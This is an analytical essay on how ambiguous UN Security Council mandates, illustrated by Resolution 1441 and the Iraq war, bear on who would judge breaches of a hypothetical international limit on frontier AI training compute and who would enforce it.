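# Ambiguous International Mandates and the Enforcement of Limits on Frontier AI Training

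## Who may bind states, judge breaches and authorise force

An international mandate is a decision by an international body that sets obligations for states or gives someone power to act on that body's behalf. The best-known mandates are resolutions of the United Nations Security Council, the fifteen-member organ with primary responsibility for international peace. Many of them are precise about what a country must do but vague about who decides whether it has disobeyed, or what other countries may then do. Negotiators often accept this vagueness because a clearer text would not pass. No such binding mandate limits the training of AI systems, but people have proposed limits, and a mandate imposing them could be vague in the same way.

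Suppose the Council adopted a resolution that forbids training any AI model with more than a fixed amount of computing. One government then accuses another of exceeding the limit, and the accused government replies that it ran two separate jobs, each below the limit. The resolution has no clause on who decides whether this is a breach or what follows if it is. May the accuser stop selling chips to the other country, freeze its assets or bomb the data centre? Somebody would have to make a *determination*, the formal decision that a state has violated its obligation, and choose a *response*, which can range from a warning through sanctions to force. The organ to which a mandate gives either power is its *central body*. Where the mandate names none, states fall back on the UN Charter and the general law of state responsibility.

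### What a limit on frontier training would measure

Frontier training is the training of the most capable general-purpose AI models. During training, computers repeatedly adjust a model's numerical parameters until its outputs fit the data, and every adjustment takes a vast number of additions and multiplications. Each of these is a floating-point operation (FLOP), and the total for a run is its training compute. A rough estimate multiplies the number of chips by the operations each performs per second and by the length of the run in seconds. For example, a hypothetical 10,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for 100 days, would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a run legally needs permission or is illegal.

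Large training runs are easier to regulate at the point of creation than most software, because they need thousands of specialised chips from a narrow supply chain, while anyone can write most software on an ordinary computer. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how inspectors could count the chips in data centres and install cameras to make sure that none leave. A data centre could also keep a register of its jobs, let inspectors check it, and show that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run. They acknowledge that compute is only sometimes a good proxy for danger, that better algorithms get more out of each operation, and that regulators may one day have to look at what developers do to a model after its main training run. While large runs are legal, they happen in a few large data centres, but a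 government that wanted to cheat would have reason to spread the work over many small sites. Inspectors and governments are therefore quite likely to disagree over whether two jobs were really one.

### The powers in the UN Charter

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids members to threaten or use force against another state's territory or political independence. An air strike on a foreign data centre falls under that ban. The two main exceptions are force authorised by the Security Council and self-defence under Article 51 "if an armed attack occurs". States disagree about how far self-defence permits force before an attack has happened.

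The Security Council can bind states because UN members agree, in Article 25 of the Charter, to accept and carry out its decisions. Article 103 puts Charter obligations above those in any other international agreement, so a Council embargo on chips would override a trade treaty that promised their delivery. Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, as training a model on its own soil appears to be, but makes an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII, the part of the Charter that deals with threats to the peace.

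Under Article 39 of Chapter VII, the Council determines whether a situation threatens the peace or has already broken it, and whether a state has committed aggression. This is a judgment about danger, which is separate from whether a state broke a rule. A training run slightly over a compute limit might violate the limit without threatening anyone, while a dangerous run might stay under it. The Council has discussed AI several times, most recently in an informal dialogue on 2 September 2026, but the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* describes AI's implications for Article 39 as still underdeveloped. Once the Council has found a threat, Article 41 lets it order measures short of armed force, such as cutting trade, communications or diplomatic relations. Article 42 lets it use force if it considers that those measures would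 be inadequate or have proved so, which means it does not have to try them first.

Under Article 43 of the UN Charter, members were to place troops at the Security Council's disposal through special agreements. Those agreements proved too hard to conclude, so the Council began *authorising* willing states instead, which means permitting them to do something otherwise unlawful, above all to use force. In his January 2026 briefing on *Reaffirming international rule of law*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Council that it alone can give this permission, and that no coalition or rival organisation has the legal power to bind all UN members on peace and security.

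Under Article 27(3), Security Council decisions on anything but procedure need nine of the fifteen votes, including the concurring votes of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). Any permanent member can therefore veto a decision by voting against it, but by long practice an abstention does not count as a veto. A party to a dispute must abstain from votes on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI and Article 52(3), but not from votes under Chapter VII. A permanent member accused of an illegal training run could therefore veto the determination, the sanctions and the authorisation of force against itself.

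### "Decides", "calls upon" and "authorises"

Much of the law in a resolution sits in its verbs.

| Verb | Usual effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decides | Creates a duty | Arms embargo on Lebanon, Resolution 1701 (2006) |
| Demands, requires | Creates a duty if the context points that way | North Korean missiles, Resolution 1695 (2006) |
| Calls upon | Unclear | Inspecting cargo to and from Iran, Resolution 1803 (2008) |
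| Urges, invites | Recommends | Ivorian parties and sanctions experts, Resolution 1782 (2007) |
| Authorises | Permits, without obliging | Force to expel Iraq from Kuwait, Resolution 678 (1990) |

Resolutions that open with "acting under Chapter VII" usually contain some non-binding paragraphs, so the phrase alone does not establish that a given paragraph is binding, according to *Security Council Action Under Chapter VII* (2008), a study by Security Council Report, a research organisation that follows the Council. Resolution 1803, for example, tightened mandatory sanctions on Iran but only asked states to inspect cargo.

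The phrase "calls upon" has caused the most trouble. In 1970 the Council declared South Africa's presence in Namibia illegal and called upon all states to refrain from dealings with South Africa that were inconsistent with that declaration. The International Court of Justice held in its *Advisory Opinion of 21 June 1971* that this was binding. The judges looked at the terms of the resolution, the discussions that led to it, the Charter articles it invoked and the surrounding circumstances, and gave weight to an earlier resolution in the series that had recalled members' obligations under Article 25. They also held that Article 25 covers decisions made outside Chapter VII. France and Britain disagreed, arguing that the Council can bind states only after it has found a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Olvera Amado notes in *Binding or Not?* that the Court's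 test remains controversial, partly because its criteria are unclear. In 1966 the Council had even used "calls upon" to authorise force, when it called upon Britain to stop oil tankers bound for Southern Rhodesia, by force if necessary.

Security Council Report observes that only the Security Council can authoritatively interpret its own resolutions. When Council members disagree about what a resolution meant, no outside body can settle the dispute for them.

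If the Security Council *decides* that no state shall allow training above a threshold, every member must obey, but none gains a right to attack a member that does not. An authorisation permits members to use force without obliging them to, as when the Council recommended in 1950 that members help South Korea repel the North's attack. Modern authorisations usually combine a finding under Article 39, the Chapter VII phrase and an explicit decision to authorise force. Members who fear that others will read force into a sanctions text ask for a reference to Article 41 alone, as in the 2006 resolutions on North Korea and Iran. In some of these cases Russia and China pressed for clarity, and they had reason to, because Resolution 1441 of 2002 had warned Iraq of "serious consequences" without settling what would happen if the Council met and then did not act. Kirgis (2002) pointed out this gap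 within days in *Security Council Resolution 1441 on Iraq's Final Opportunity to Comply*.

### A resolution compared with a treaty that has its own council

States could also write a limit on training into a treaty and set up an executive council to run it, as they did for chemical weapons. The two routes differ most in which states they bind.

A binding Security Council decision applies to all UN members, including those that voted against it and those with no seat on the Council, as the International Court of Justice held in the Namibia case. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties it can impose obligations on another state only if that state expressly accepts them in writing. A country could therefore avoid an AI treaty's limits on training by not joining. A binding Council resolution would remove that option, but any of the five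 permanent members could veto it.

A treaty has the advantage that its drafters choose the voting rule. They can leave out vetoes or exclude an accused state from the vote on its own case. But they cannot empower the treaty's council to authorise force, because Article 2(4) of the UN Charter protects states whether or not they have joined the treaty, and Article 103 gives Charter obligations priority over those in other treaties. The council can suspend a member's privileges or recommend sanctions, but for any use of force it must go to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto the request.

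Breach also has a more settled meaning in treaty law, where a *material breach* is an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its purpose. A material breach entitles a specially affected party to suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Kirgis describes Chapter VII resolutions as similar but not identical to multilateral treaties, and states have argued over how far the treaty rules on breach apply to them.

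Neither instrument easily binds the companies that train most frontier models. The Council has addressed demands to armed groups and individuals, but it is uncertain whether these are legally binding on them. The firm obligation falls on states, including their courts and legislatures. A state that failed to pass a law holding its AI developers to a Council limit would be in violation, even if it had trained no models.

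### Unilateral enforcement and its types

Unilateral enforcement is coercion of a suspected violator by one state, or by a self-chosen group of states, without a decision by the central body permitting it. The term therefore covers twenty allies who bomb a data centre on their own initiative, but not a single state that does so with the Council's authorisation. Some unilateral enforcement is lawful.

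*Forcible action*, such as an air strike, a naval blockade or a commando raid, is unlawful without Security Council authorisation unless it qualifies as self-defence. A vote in a regional alliance cannot replace that authorisation, because Article 53 of the UN Charter requires it for enforcement by regional bodies too. Lawyers still dispute whether a cyberattack that disables a data centre amounts to force.

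*Countermeasures* are acts that would normally break an obligation towards another state but that the law excuses as a reply to that state's own wrong. Freezing a government's assets can be one. The International Law Commission (2001), the UN body of experts that codifies international law, set the conditions in its articles on state responsibility. The injured state must first demand compliance and offer to negotiate. Its measures must be proportionate, temporary and as far as possible reversible, because they are meant to bring the other state back into compliance, not to punish it. The final printed text (International Law Commission, 2007) rules out force altogether. The International Court of Justice applied the proportionality requirement when Czechoslovakia diverted the Danube in reply to Hungary's breach of a treaty on joint river works. It found the diversion disproportionate and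 therefore unlawful.

Two of the International Law Commission's points matter when a mandate names no judge. First, a state that takes countermeasures on its own assessment of the facts does so at its own risk, and if the other side turns out to have complied, the state that took them has itself broken the law. In the case of the two training jobs, the accuser would bear the risk that its intelligence was wrong. Second, the right to take countermeasures belongs to the *injured* state, and it is unclear who is injured by a training run that has so far harmed nobody. Countermeasures by states that have suffered no injury of their own are controversial, and the Commission called the practice "embryonic". Treaty drafters can settle the matter by excluding countermeasures. Members of the World Trade Organization, for example, must get permission from its Dispute Settlement Body before they suspend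 trade concessions in response to a violation.

*Retorsion* is unfriendly conduct that violates no obligation, such as breaking off diplomatic contacts or ending voluntary aid. Refusing to sell chips is retorsion unless the seller has promised by treaty to supply them. The refusal would then breach the treaty and need to be justified as a countermeasure.

"Sanctions" is a looser term, and Chapter VII uses only the word "measures". Sanctions that the Council orders under Article 41 bind every member and are not unilateral. Each measure that a government adopts on its own must be classified as retorsion or a countermeasure, and a single package can contain both. The classification matters because retorsion requires no prior wrong. A government may therefore cut off chip sales on suspicion alone, and it remains free to do so if a resolution does not mention responses.

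## Intentional ambiguity and the Iraq resolutions

Negotiators who cannot agree sometimes adopt wording they know will support opposing readings, because each side prefers it to no text. This is called *intentional ambiguity*. The most disputed example is Resolution 1441 on Iraq, which the Security Council adopted unanimously on 8 November 2002. When the United States and Britain invaded Iraq four months later, they said the Council had authorised the invasion, while France and Russia said it had not. Byers (2004), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, concludes that the Council's members almost certainly intended the ambiguities, or were at least aware of them.

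Careless drafting can leave a text just as unclear, since delegates often settle complicated matters in a hurry. The gap is then unintentional, and the drafters may agree at once on how to fill it. A vague term has a shared meaning, but exactly what it covers is unclear. If the Council forbade the training of "very large" AI models, governments would agree on what kind of rule it was but argue about how large a model had to be. A grant of discretion also leaves the outcome open, but it specifies who will decide. In Resolution 940 (1994), for example, the Council authorised force in Haiti and provided that the mission would end once the Council itself determined that a secure environment existed.

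Suppose instead that the Council capped training compute and promised only to "consider" any reported breach. One government could read this as requiring the Council to decide what happens next, and another as requiring it only to meet. Resolution 1441 contained a very similar clause.

Byers shows that such texts are common. The English version of Resolution 242, which the Council adopted after the Six-Day War of 1967, calls for Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict", which arguably lets it keep some of them. The French version says "des territoires occupés", *the* occupied territories, which suggests all of them. According to the French jurist Guy de Lacharrière, there would have been no resolution without this mismatch, because some delegates would accept only the English text and others only the French.

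The 1979 convention against hostage-taking reaffirms the principles of the UN Charter but neither grants nor denies a right to rescue hostages by force, the question that had prompted it. Three years earlier, Israeli commandos had freed hostages at Entebbe airport in Uganda without Uganda's consent. Developed countries wanted as much freedom as possible to protect their citizens, while developing countries feared that rescue would become a pretext for intervention.

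An ambiguous text can favour one side, because later arguments have to start from its words. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property lets members refuse patents on plants, but its next sentence obliges them to protect plant varieties, and the parties agreed to review the clause after four years. Byers expects the review to favour protection, because the agreement exists to spread intellectual property rules. In the Iraq negotiations, the United States and Britain gained a similar advantage when the other Security Council members accepted the phrase "material breach", knowing how the two governments interpreted it.

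### From the Gulf War to the bombing of 1998

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. In Resolution 678, adopted that November, the Security Council gave Iraq until 15 January 1991 to comply and authorised states cooperating with Kuwait "to use all necessary means" if it did not. The authorisation covered enforcing the demand for withdrawal and "all subsequent relevant resolutions", and also acting "to restore international peace and security in the area". It had no expiry date. A coalition led by the United States drove Iraq out of Kuwait in early 1991.

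That April, the Council set the terms of a formal ceasefire in Resolution 687. Iraq had to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles, and let inspectors verify that it had done so. The Council also decided to take "such further steps as may be required" to implement the resolution. It did not state whether the 1990 authorisation had ended or was only suspended.

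The *revival argument*, which depends on that silence, is that a later breach by Iraq could bring the suspended authorisation back into force. Britain relied on it in January 1993, when Western aircraft bombed Iraq after the Council's president had condemned particular violations of the ceasefire. The UN's chief lawyer, Carl-August Fleischhauer, had supported the argument in an August 1992 opinion, on the condition that the Council assess whether Iraq had committed a breach.

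Lobel and Ratner (1999) recount in *Bypassing the Security Council* that American officials threatened a major attack in early 1998 unless Iraq gave weapons inspectors unconditional access. The officials insisted that existing resolutions authorized an attack, but other permanent members of the Security Council denied it. Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, went to Baghdad and returned with an agreement on inspections, which the Council endorsed in March. A State Department spokesman said the wording of that endorsement was "not as relevant" as the private discussions behind it.

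In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq anyway, saying it had again failed to meet its inspection obligations. Both sides repeated their legal arguments from February. Britain relied on Resolution 1205, which the Council had passed that November, but its Foreign and Commonwealth Office (FCO) later conceded in an internal legal paper that its reading of the resolution was controversial. Many of Britain's partners had thought the legal basis was insufficient because the Council had not explicitly authorised force.

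The rest of the Council learned from the bombing how London and Washington would use a finding of breach. Lord Goldsmith, the British Attorney General at the time of the 2003 invasion, later testified about this to Britain's public inquiry into the war. According to the Iraq Inquiry's *Advice on the Legal Basis for Military Action*, he said members knew from 1998 that "without a firebreak" the two governments would treat a new finding as permission to attack that same day.

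### How the Council drafted Resolution 1441

The Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK Strategy and Options, September to November 2002* uses British files to trace the eight weeks of negotiations. In mid-September, Foreign Secretary Jack Straw told Prime Minister Tony Blair that "all necessary measures" looked impossible to negotiate, because Britain's ambassador to the UN thought China, France and Russia would never accept it. Straw also reported that the United States would "adamantly oppose" any requirement for a second resolution. France wanted two resolutions, which Straw considered dangerous because the second would give France and Russia a veto over military action. Each side could therefore block the clear text the other wanted.

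*Postscript on "The Serious Consequences of Word Games"* (Scott, 2010) prints the American and British draft of 21 October beside the resolution the Council adopted.

| Matter | Draft of 21 October | Resolution 1441 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing violations | Iraq is "still" in "material breach" (paragraph 1) | Iraq "has been and remains in material breach" (paragraph 1) |
| Another chance | No such paragraph | "a final opportunity to comply with its disarmament obligations" (paragraph 2) |
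| Later violations | False statements and failure to cooperate fully "shall constitute further material breach" (paragraph 2) | The same, with the addition "and will be reported to the Council for assessment" (paragraph 4) |
| Inspectors | Must "report immediately" any interference or failure to disarm (paragraph 11) | Unchanged (paragraph 11) |
| Council meeting | To "consider the situation" and "restore" peace and security (paragraph 12) | To "consider the situation" and "secure" peace and security (paragraph 12) |
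| Warning | Reminder of "serious consequences" (paragraph 3) | The same reminder, with "in that context" added (paragraph 13) |

The sponsors changed two words on the last afternoon. An intermediate draft had provided for assessment under paragraphs "11 or 12". They changed "or" to "and", which tied a report by the inspectors more firmly to a meeting of the Council. They also replaced "restore" with "secure". "Restore" had echoed the 1990 authorisation, and Kirgis suggested that dropping it could imply that the situation had changed. According to press reports from the time, collected by Scott, the two changes won over President Putin late that night. Syria's president agreed minutes before the vote, after telephone calls from Annan and from President Jacques Chirac of France, who argued that a yes vote made war less likely.

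Neither change settled whether the Council had to *decide* anything before states could use force. Russia's deputy foreign minister said that under the accepted text members would meet "and decide on further action", but paragraph 12 uses only the verb "consider".

After the vote, governments on both sides agreed that the resolution contained no *automaticity*. A mandate has automaticity if a response follows a breach without a further decision. The American ambassador promised that there were no "hidden triggers" and that any further breach would return to the Council "for discussions". He added that if the Council then failed to act decisively, nothing in the resolution would stop a member state from defending itself or enforcing UN resolutions. Britain's ambassador also promised a discussion. France said that "all elements of automaticity" had disappeared, and China, France and Russia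 stated jointly that the Council would take a position on the inspectors' report. Ireland said that any action was for the Council to decide. Only Mexico said outright that force would need the Council's prior explicit authorisation.

The shared word hid the disagreement. If states may use force once the Council has met, whatever it concludes, the response still follows the breach without a further decision, only slightly later. Scott suggests that China, France and Russia did not press the point because Iraq was listening too, and saying openly that force required another vote would have weakened the threat meant to make Iraq disarm.

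The Iraq Inquiry found that the drafters' "fixes" had created deliberate ambiguities on several key issues. It named three: how serious a failure had to be to count as a material breach, who would determine that a breach had occurred, and whether there would be a second resolution explicitly authorising force. The first is partly a matter of vagueness, since any standard of seriousness has borderline cases. The other two concern who has the power to decide whether a breach has occurred and how to respond.

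Byers cites newspaper reports from after the invasion that support the view that Security Council members were being deliberately ambiguous. In February 2003 the French ambassador in Washington reportedly urged the White House not to seek a second resolution. He warned that if the Americans went to war without trying for one, the war's legality would be "hazy", but if they tried and failed, its illegality would be "in no doubt". On this account, France preferred to keep the ambiguity.

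### What the ambiguity gave each side

Governments had different reasons to accept the text. Blair needed a plausible legal case for a sceptical public, and the Bush administration needed Blair's support. France and Russia, to which Iraq owed large debts, gained time and the return of the inspectors. Syria could avoid offending the United States without openly giving in to it.

Byers also argues that the ambiguity protected the general rules on force. In 2002 President Bush had claimed a broad right to strike first against developing threats, and had told the General Assembly that the UN risked irrelevance if it did not act. If he had gone to war on that doctrine alone and won wide support, the law of self-defence might have loosened for every state. Resolution 1441 meant he could cite a different legal basis. Because each side could hold a defensible legal position, the dispute was, in Byers's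 word, "de-legalized" and became a political one. The rule that force requires self-defence or the Council's permission remained in place.

British conduct fits this account. The government based its public case on the Council's resolutions, and Goldsmith told Blair that there was no right of pre-emption except against an imminent attack. American conduct fits it less well, because US government lawyers also claimed anticipatory self-defence. White (2004), in *The Will and Authority of the Security Council after Iraq*, stresses the damage that permanent members do to the Council when they misread its resolutions. He quotes Hans Blix, who had led the UN weapons inspectors, as saying that the war had hurt the Council's authority.

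The ambiguity that protected the rule may also have made it easier to break, a difficulty Byers does not resolve. Britain's senior commanders insisted on explicit legal cover before they would fight, and Goldsmith might not have been able to give it if the resolution had been clearer. Nobody can know whether Britain would then have stayed out, or whether the United States would have gone ahead without Britain and on a more radical legal theory.

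### The revival argument and the objections to it

Goldsmith set out the argument in confidential advice to Blair on 7 March 2003. The advice was later leaked and appears in The Guardian's *Full text* (2005). On 17 March he gave Parliament a version in nine short points that left out the doubts in his advice. Each of the argument's premises is open to challenge.

The argument begins with Resolution 678, in which the Security Council authorised states both to liberate Kuwait and to restore peace and security "in the area". It works only if the second aim was wider than the first and outlived the war. Orakhelashvili, in *Submission to the Inquiry on the UK's Legal Justification*, replies that the invasion of Kuwait was the only breach of the peace then before the Council, so reversing it restored the peace. The lawyer Christopher Greenwood objects that the phrase "in the area" would then add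 nothing. Orakhelashvili answers that the Council never formulated any aim under that phrase beyond Kuwait.

The argument also requires that the authorisation survived the ceasefire. Goldsmith held that Resolution 687 only suspended it and that no later resolution had terminated it. Opponents point to Resolution 686 of March 1991, in which the Council looked forward to a "definitive end to the hostilities". They add that the Council reserved any further steps for itself in Resolution 687, and that disarmament had not been one of its aims when it authorised force in 1990.

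The next claim is that a material breach of the ceasefire revives the authorisation. This resembles the treaty rule that lets a specially affected party suspend an agreement after a material breach. Byers records the objection that the ceasefire agreement was between Iraq and the Council, so the coalition states had no agreement of their own to suspend. The wording of Resolution 687 weakens this objection, because paragraph 33 describes a ceasefire between Iraq, Kuwait and the states cooperating with Kuwait. Kirgis raised a separate doubt about which states count as specially affected. The United States could call itself the leading target of terrorism, but other states could reply that the Council had adopted the resolutions to protect Iraq's neighbours. Orakhelashvili argues that only the Council could revive an authorisation it had suspended collectively.

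Goldsmith partly agreed with the critics on this point. In the British view, only the Council could find that a violation was serious enough to destroy the basis of the ceasefire. Britain therefore relied on paragraph 1 of Resolution 1441, in which the Council found Iraq in material breach. But the Council attached no legal consequence to that finding, and in paragraph 2 it gave Iraq a final opportunity to comply. Goldsmith accepted that paragraph 2 suspended the effect of paragraph 1.

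He also argued that past practice had made "serious consequences" an accepted way to refer to force. The Council's president had used the phrase before the 1993 bombing, and again in 1997, the year before the 1998 bombing. Critics answer that the Council's customary formula is "all necessary means", which it had used in 1990 and left out in 2002. Kirgis read paragraph 13 as a reminder of earlier warnings because its verb is "recalls".

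The argument for moving from the final opportunity to war relies on paragraph 4. If any failure to cooperate fully *shall constitute* a further material breach, the Council had made its determination in advance and Iraq's conduct would activate it. But the words "for assessment" imply that somebody still had to judge how serious a failure was. Straw had told Parliament in November 2002 that a material breach meant "something significant". Goldsmith noted that, if so, only the Council could make the assessment under Britain's own theory.

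The remaining legal step depends on the verb "consider" in paragraph 12. France and Russia had proposed that the Council be required to *decide* what to do, and the sponsors had refused. Goldsmith inferred that a discussion was enough. Orakhelashvili objects that a body which declines to adopt a proposal has not adopted its opposite, a principle he draws from the World Court's Namibia opinion. In his view, "consider" neither obliges the Council to decide nor hands the decision to individual members. Goldsmith himself wrote that his inference would allow military action even if an overwhelming majority of the Council opposed force, and would make the Council's role a formality.

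Goldsmith also told Blair that the argument would hold only with "hard evidence" that Iraq had failed to comply, and that the inspectors' views would be highly significant. He concluded that a "reasonable case" existed for acting without a second resolution, although getting one would be the safest course. He added that a court might well disagree.

The weakest step in the argument seems to be its reading of paragraph 12. It treats a duty to meet as permission to act after the meeting, and it relies on a negotiating history that Goldsmith knew mainly from the American side. His evidence that France had accepted this reading consisted of "a couple of telegrams", in which French negotiators admitted only that the United States would refuse a text requiring a decision.

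### The American version

The United States did not need most of these steps, because it held that each state could judge for itself whether Iraq was in breach. Goldsmith knew of no other country that shared this view. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2002) set out the American position in *Effect of a Recent United Nations Security Council Resolution on the Authority of the President*, issued the day the Council adopted Resolution 1441. The opinion argued that the president could suspend the ceasefire "at any time" in response to earlier breaches, and that paragraph 12 promised at most a Council meeting, which could not cancel an authorisation. Kirgis, writing two days later, thought paragraph 4 made it clear that no state could end the ceasefire because of a reported failure before the Council had had a chance to consider it.

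The Office's best evidence was the Council's past practice. The Council had ended its authorisations of force in Bosnia, Somalia and Rwanda with express words or a time limit, and it had used neither for Resolution 678. But the same test would imply that the Council's 1950 recommendation that members help South Korea is still in force, because the Office's appendix lists it and records no termination. It is hard to believe that a state could rely on that recommendation for a new war today.

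The Office used the Haiti resolution in the same way. In that resolution, the Council expressly reserved the decision on when the mission would end, and the lawyers inferred that states could decide for themselves where the Council had not done so. A mandate on AI training that did not specify who decides would invite the same inference. The revival argument would be harder to apply to AI, because the Council has never authorised force over AI and so there is no authorisation to revive. The argument could arise if the Council authorised force against a violator, set no end date, and then suspended the operation in return for promises.

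A month later the Office of Legal Counsel, in *Whether False Statements or Omissions in Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Declaration* (2002), considered whether a false declaration would by itself be a further material breach. Paragraph 4 refers to false statements *and* failure to cooperate, but the Office read this "and" as "or". Otherwise, it reasoned, Iraq could file an honest declaration, attack the inspectors and still not be in further breach. This reasoning is logical, but it also meant that an omission in a declaration covering all of Iraq's weapons programmes could be enough. Russia had voted for the resolution partly because of an "and" in the same paragraph.

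### Rules against implied authorisation

Before Resolution 1441, Lobel and Ratner had proposed three rules to stop such arguments. First, apart from self-defence, states may use force only with the Council's explicit authorisation. Second, the Council should state the aims of an authorisation clearly, and states should read unclear or open-ended aims narrowly. Third, an authorisation ends with a permanent ceasefire unless the Council expressly extends it. Under these rules, Resolution 678 covered the liberation of Kuwait and expired in 1991, and no finding of breach could have revived it.

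They wanted the narrow reading to apply to a war's aims but not its tactics, because they doubted that states would accept close control of military operations. They worried that if states could infer permission from the Council's silence, its members could avoid the Council's duty to act, or refuse to act, as a body. They compared this with American presidents inferring approval for military action from spending bills, which in their view had reduced Congress's influence over the start of wars.

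The opposing view is that a Council held to such rules would often be unable to act. Lobel and Ratner cite its defenders fairly. Anthony D'Amato, writing about Israel's 1981 air strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, called a demand for "unambiguous authorization" unrealistic, given how politics and acquiescence interact. Jane Stromseth discussed the safe havens that Western forces set up inside Iraq in 1991. The allies relied on Resolution 688, which did not clearly authorise the havens, and its ambiguity allowed China to tolerate the operation without formally approving it. If explicit authorisation had been necessary, China would have had to approve or block the operation. Threats of force can also add bargaining power. Both Annan and Chirac acknowledged that the American and British threat had helped to produce the inspection agreement of February 1998.

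Lobel and Ratner did not dispute Annan's judgment, but pointed out that threats had failed to persuade Iraq in 1991 and 1993. The safe havens are a harder case for them, because their rules would have had a real drawback there. This objection is much weaker for Iraq in 2003, because France and Russia openly denied that they had consented to anything, whereas the ambiguity in 1991 was meant to allow tacit consent.

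### Interpretation when no court has jurisdiction

International law has fairly settled rules for reading treaties. Under the Vienna Convention, an interpreter starts from the ordinary meaning of the words in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose, and turns to the negotiating history mainly to confirm that meaning or to clarify it when it remains unclear. There is less guidance for Security Council resolutions. The International Court of Justice did not rank the factors it weighed in its Namibia opinion. In its 2010 opinion on Kosovo's declaration of independence, the Court said that the treaty rules "may provide guidance", but that resolutions require attention to other factors because a single collective body issues them through a very different process. The Court mentioned members' statements at the time of adoption, other resolutions on the same issue, and later practice.

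Lawyers draw opposite presumptions from this. Michael Wood, the Foreign Office's chief legal adviser in 2003, had written that an interpreter should look for the Council's intention in the light of the whole background and give less weight to fine points of language. Byers thinks this approach easily leads to a presumption that the Council wants its demands enforced. The German jurist Jochen Frowein argues that the state targeted by a resolution had no part in drafting it, so a neutral reader should not assume that the Council meant to override that state's sovereignty. In his view, force is lawful only where the Council has clearly authorised it. Orakhelashvili would simply apply the rules for interpreting treaties.

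Byers attributes much of the dispute over Iraq to these differences of method, and believes that most governments sincerely held the views they defended. The British files complicate this explanation, because Wood's method evidently did not determine his advice. His method is supposed to favour enforcement, but he advised throughout the negotiations that the drafts did not authorise force without a further decision by the Council.

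A court could have chosen between the readings, but none had jurisdiction over the dispute. Goldsmith thought a case was most likely to arise through a request by the UN General Assembly for an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice. Without such a request, each government had only its own lawyers to satisfy. Goldsmith followed earlier British practice, under which a "reasonable case" was enough for military action, and he explained this as a case one could argue in court with a reasonable prospect of success. Orakhelashvili objects that international law contains no such standard, and that the standard would allow a government to fight a war that a court would find unlawful.

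By early March 2003 the sponsors were seeking a second resolution after all. Their draft of 7 March provided that Iraq would have failed to take its final opportunity unless the Council concluded by 17 March that Iraq was cooperating fully. Iraq would therefore have been in default if the Council did nothing, and the United States or Britain could have vetoed any finding in its favour. The 2015 mechanism for restoring UN sanctions on Iran later gave a similar advantage to states that wanted the sanctions back. The sponsors could not win enough support for their draft, and Goldsmith advised that they could not ignore a veto by calling it unreasonable.

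On 6 March Blair had told his Cabinet that it was for the Security Council to determine whether Iraq had cooperated fully. A week later Goldsmith, who had previously seen a "reasonable case" that force was lawful without another resolution, concluded that this was the "better view". His office then asked Blair to confirm that Iraq had committed further material breaches, since this was "a judgment for the Prime Minister". On 15 March Blair's private secretary replied that it was Blair's "unequivocal view" that Iraq had done so. The Council never made its own determination. The Iraq Inquiry criticised the government for not putting the question, with formal advice, to a committee of senior ministers.

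## Who decides that a violation has occurred

Before the invasion of Iraq, UN inspectors reported what they had found, and Tony Blair declared Iraq in breach. His government then joined the United States in choosing the response. Finding the facts, deciding that they amount to a violation, and triggering the consequences are separate powers, though people often treat them as one.

The powers to report the facts, declare a violation and impose penalties can belong to different bodies, as they did in Iran's case. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, reported that Iran had hidden nuclear work. The agency's 35-state Board of Governors declared in September 2005 that this was non-compliance. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions in December 2006.

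In the dispute over the two training jobs, inspectors might establish from a data centre's logs that the jobs had exchanged data. Someone would still have to decide the legal question of whether that makes them a single run above the limit, and the political question of whether it justifies a chip embargo. States have divided the powers to establish facts, interpret the limit and choose a response in several ways.

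| Arrangement | Who finds the facts | Who declares the breach | Who sets off the consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA referral | Inspectors | Board of Governors, by majority | Mainly the Security Council, subject to veto |
| Resolution 2231 on Iran | No designated body | Any participant, by complaining | A 30-day clock, unless the Council votes to stop it |
| Chemical weapons in Syria after 2018 | Investigators of the chemical weapons organisation | The organisation's member states, by vote | The same member states for membership rights, the Security Council for sanctions or force |

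### A board that votes and refers the case onward

The IAEA checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. Its inspectors work under a safeguards agreement with each state. Under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, they report any non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to remedy at once any non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred", and it "shall report" the non-compliance to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state does not correct it within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off the agency's assistance and ask for the return of nuclear materials. The agency can also suspend a persistent violator's membership rights, but it cannot order a trade embargo.

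The Board decides most questions by a simple majority of those voting, so no state has a veto. On 12 June 2025 it found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against.

The IAEA's Board gave its reasons in its resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Inspectors had found man-made uranium particles at sites Iran had never declared, and Iran had offered no technically credible explanation. The agency had concluded that three of the sites belonged to a secret programme that ran until the early 2000s. The Board ruled that Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate over this material was non-compliance.

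In the same resolution, the Board found that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material, a finding that requires no proof of diversion. A mandate on frontier training could allow the same kind of finding. Its central body could then act against a government for locking inspectors out of a data centre, even if nobody could show what had run there.

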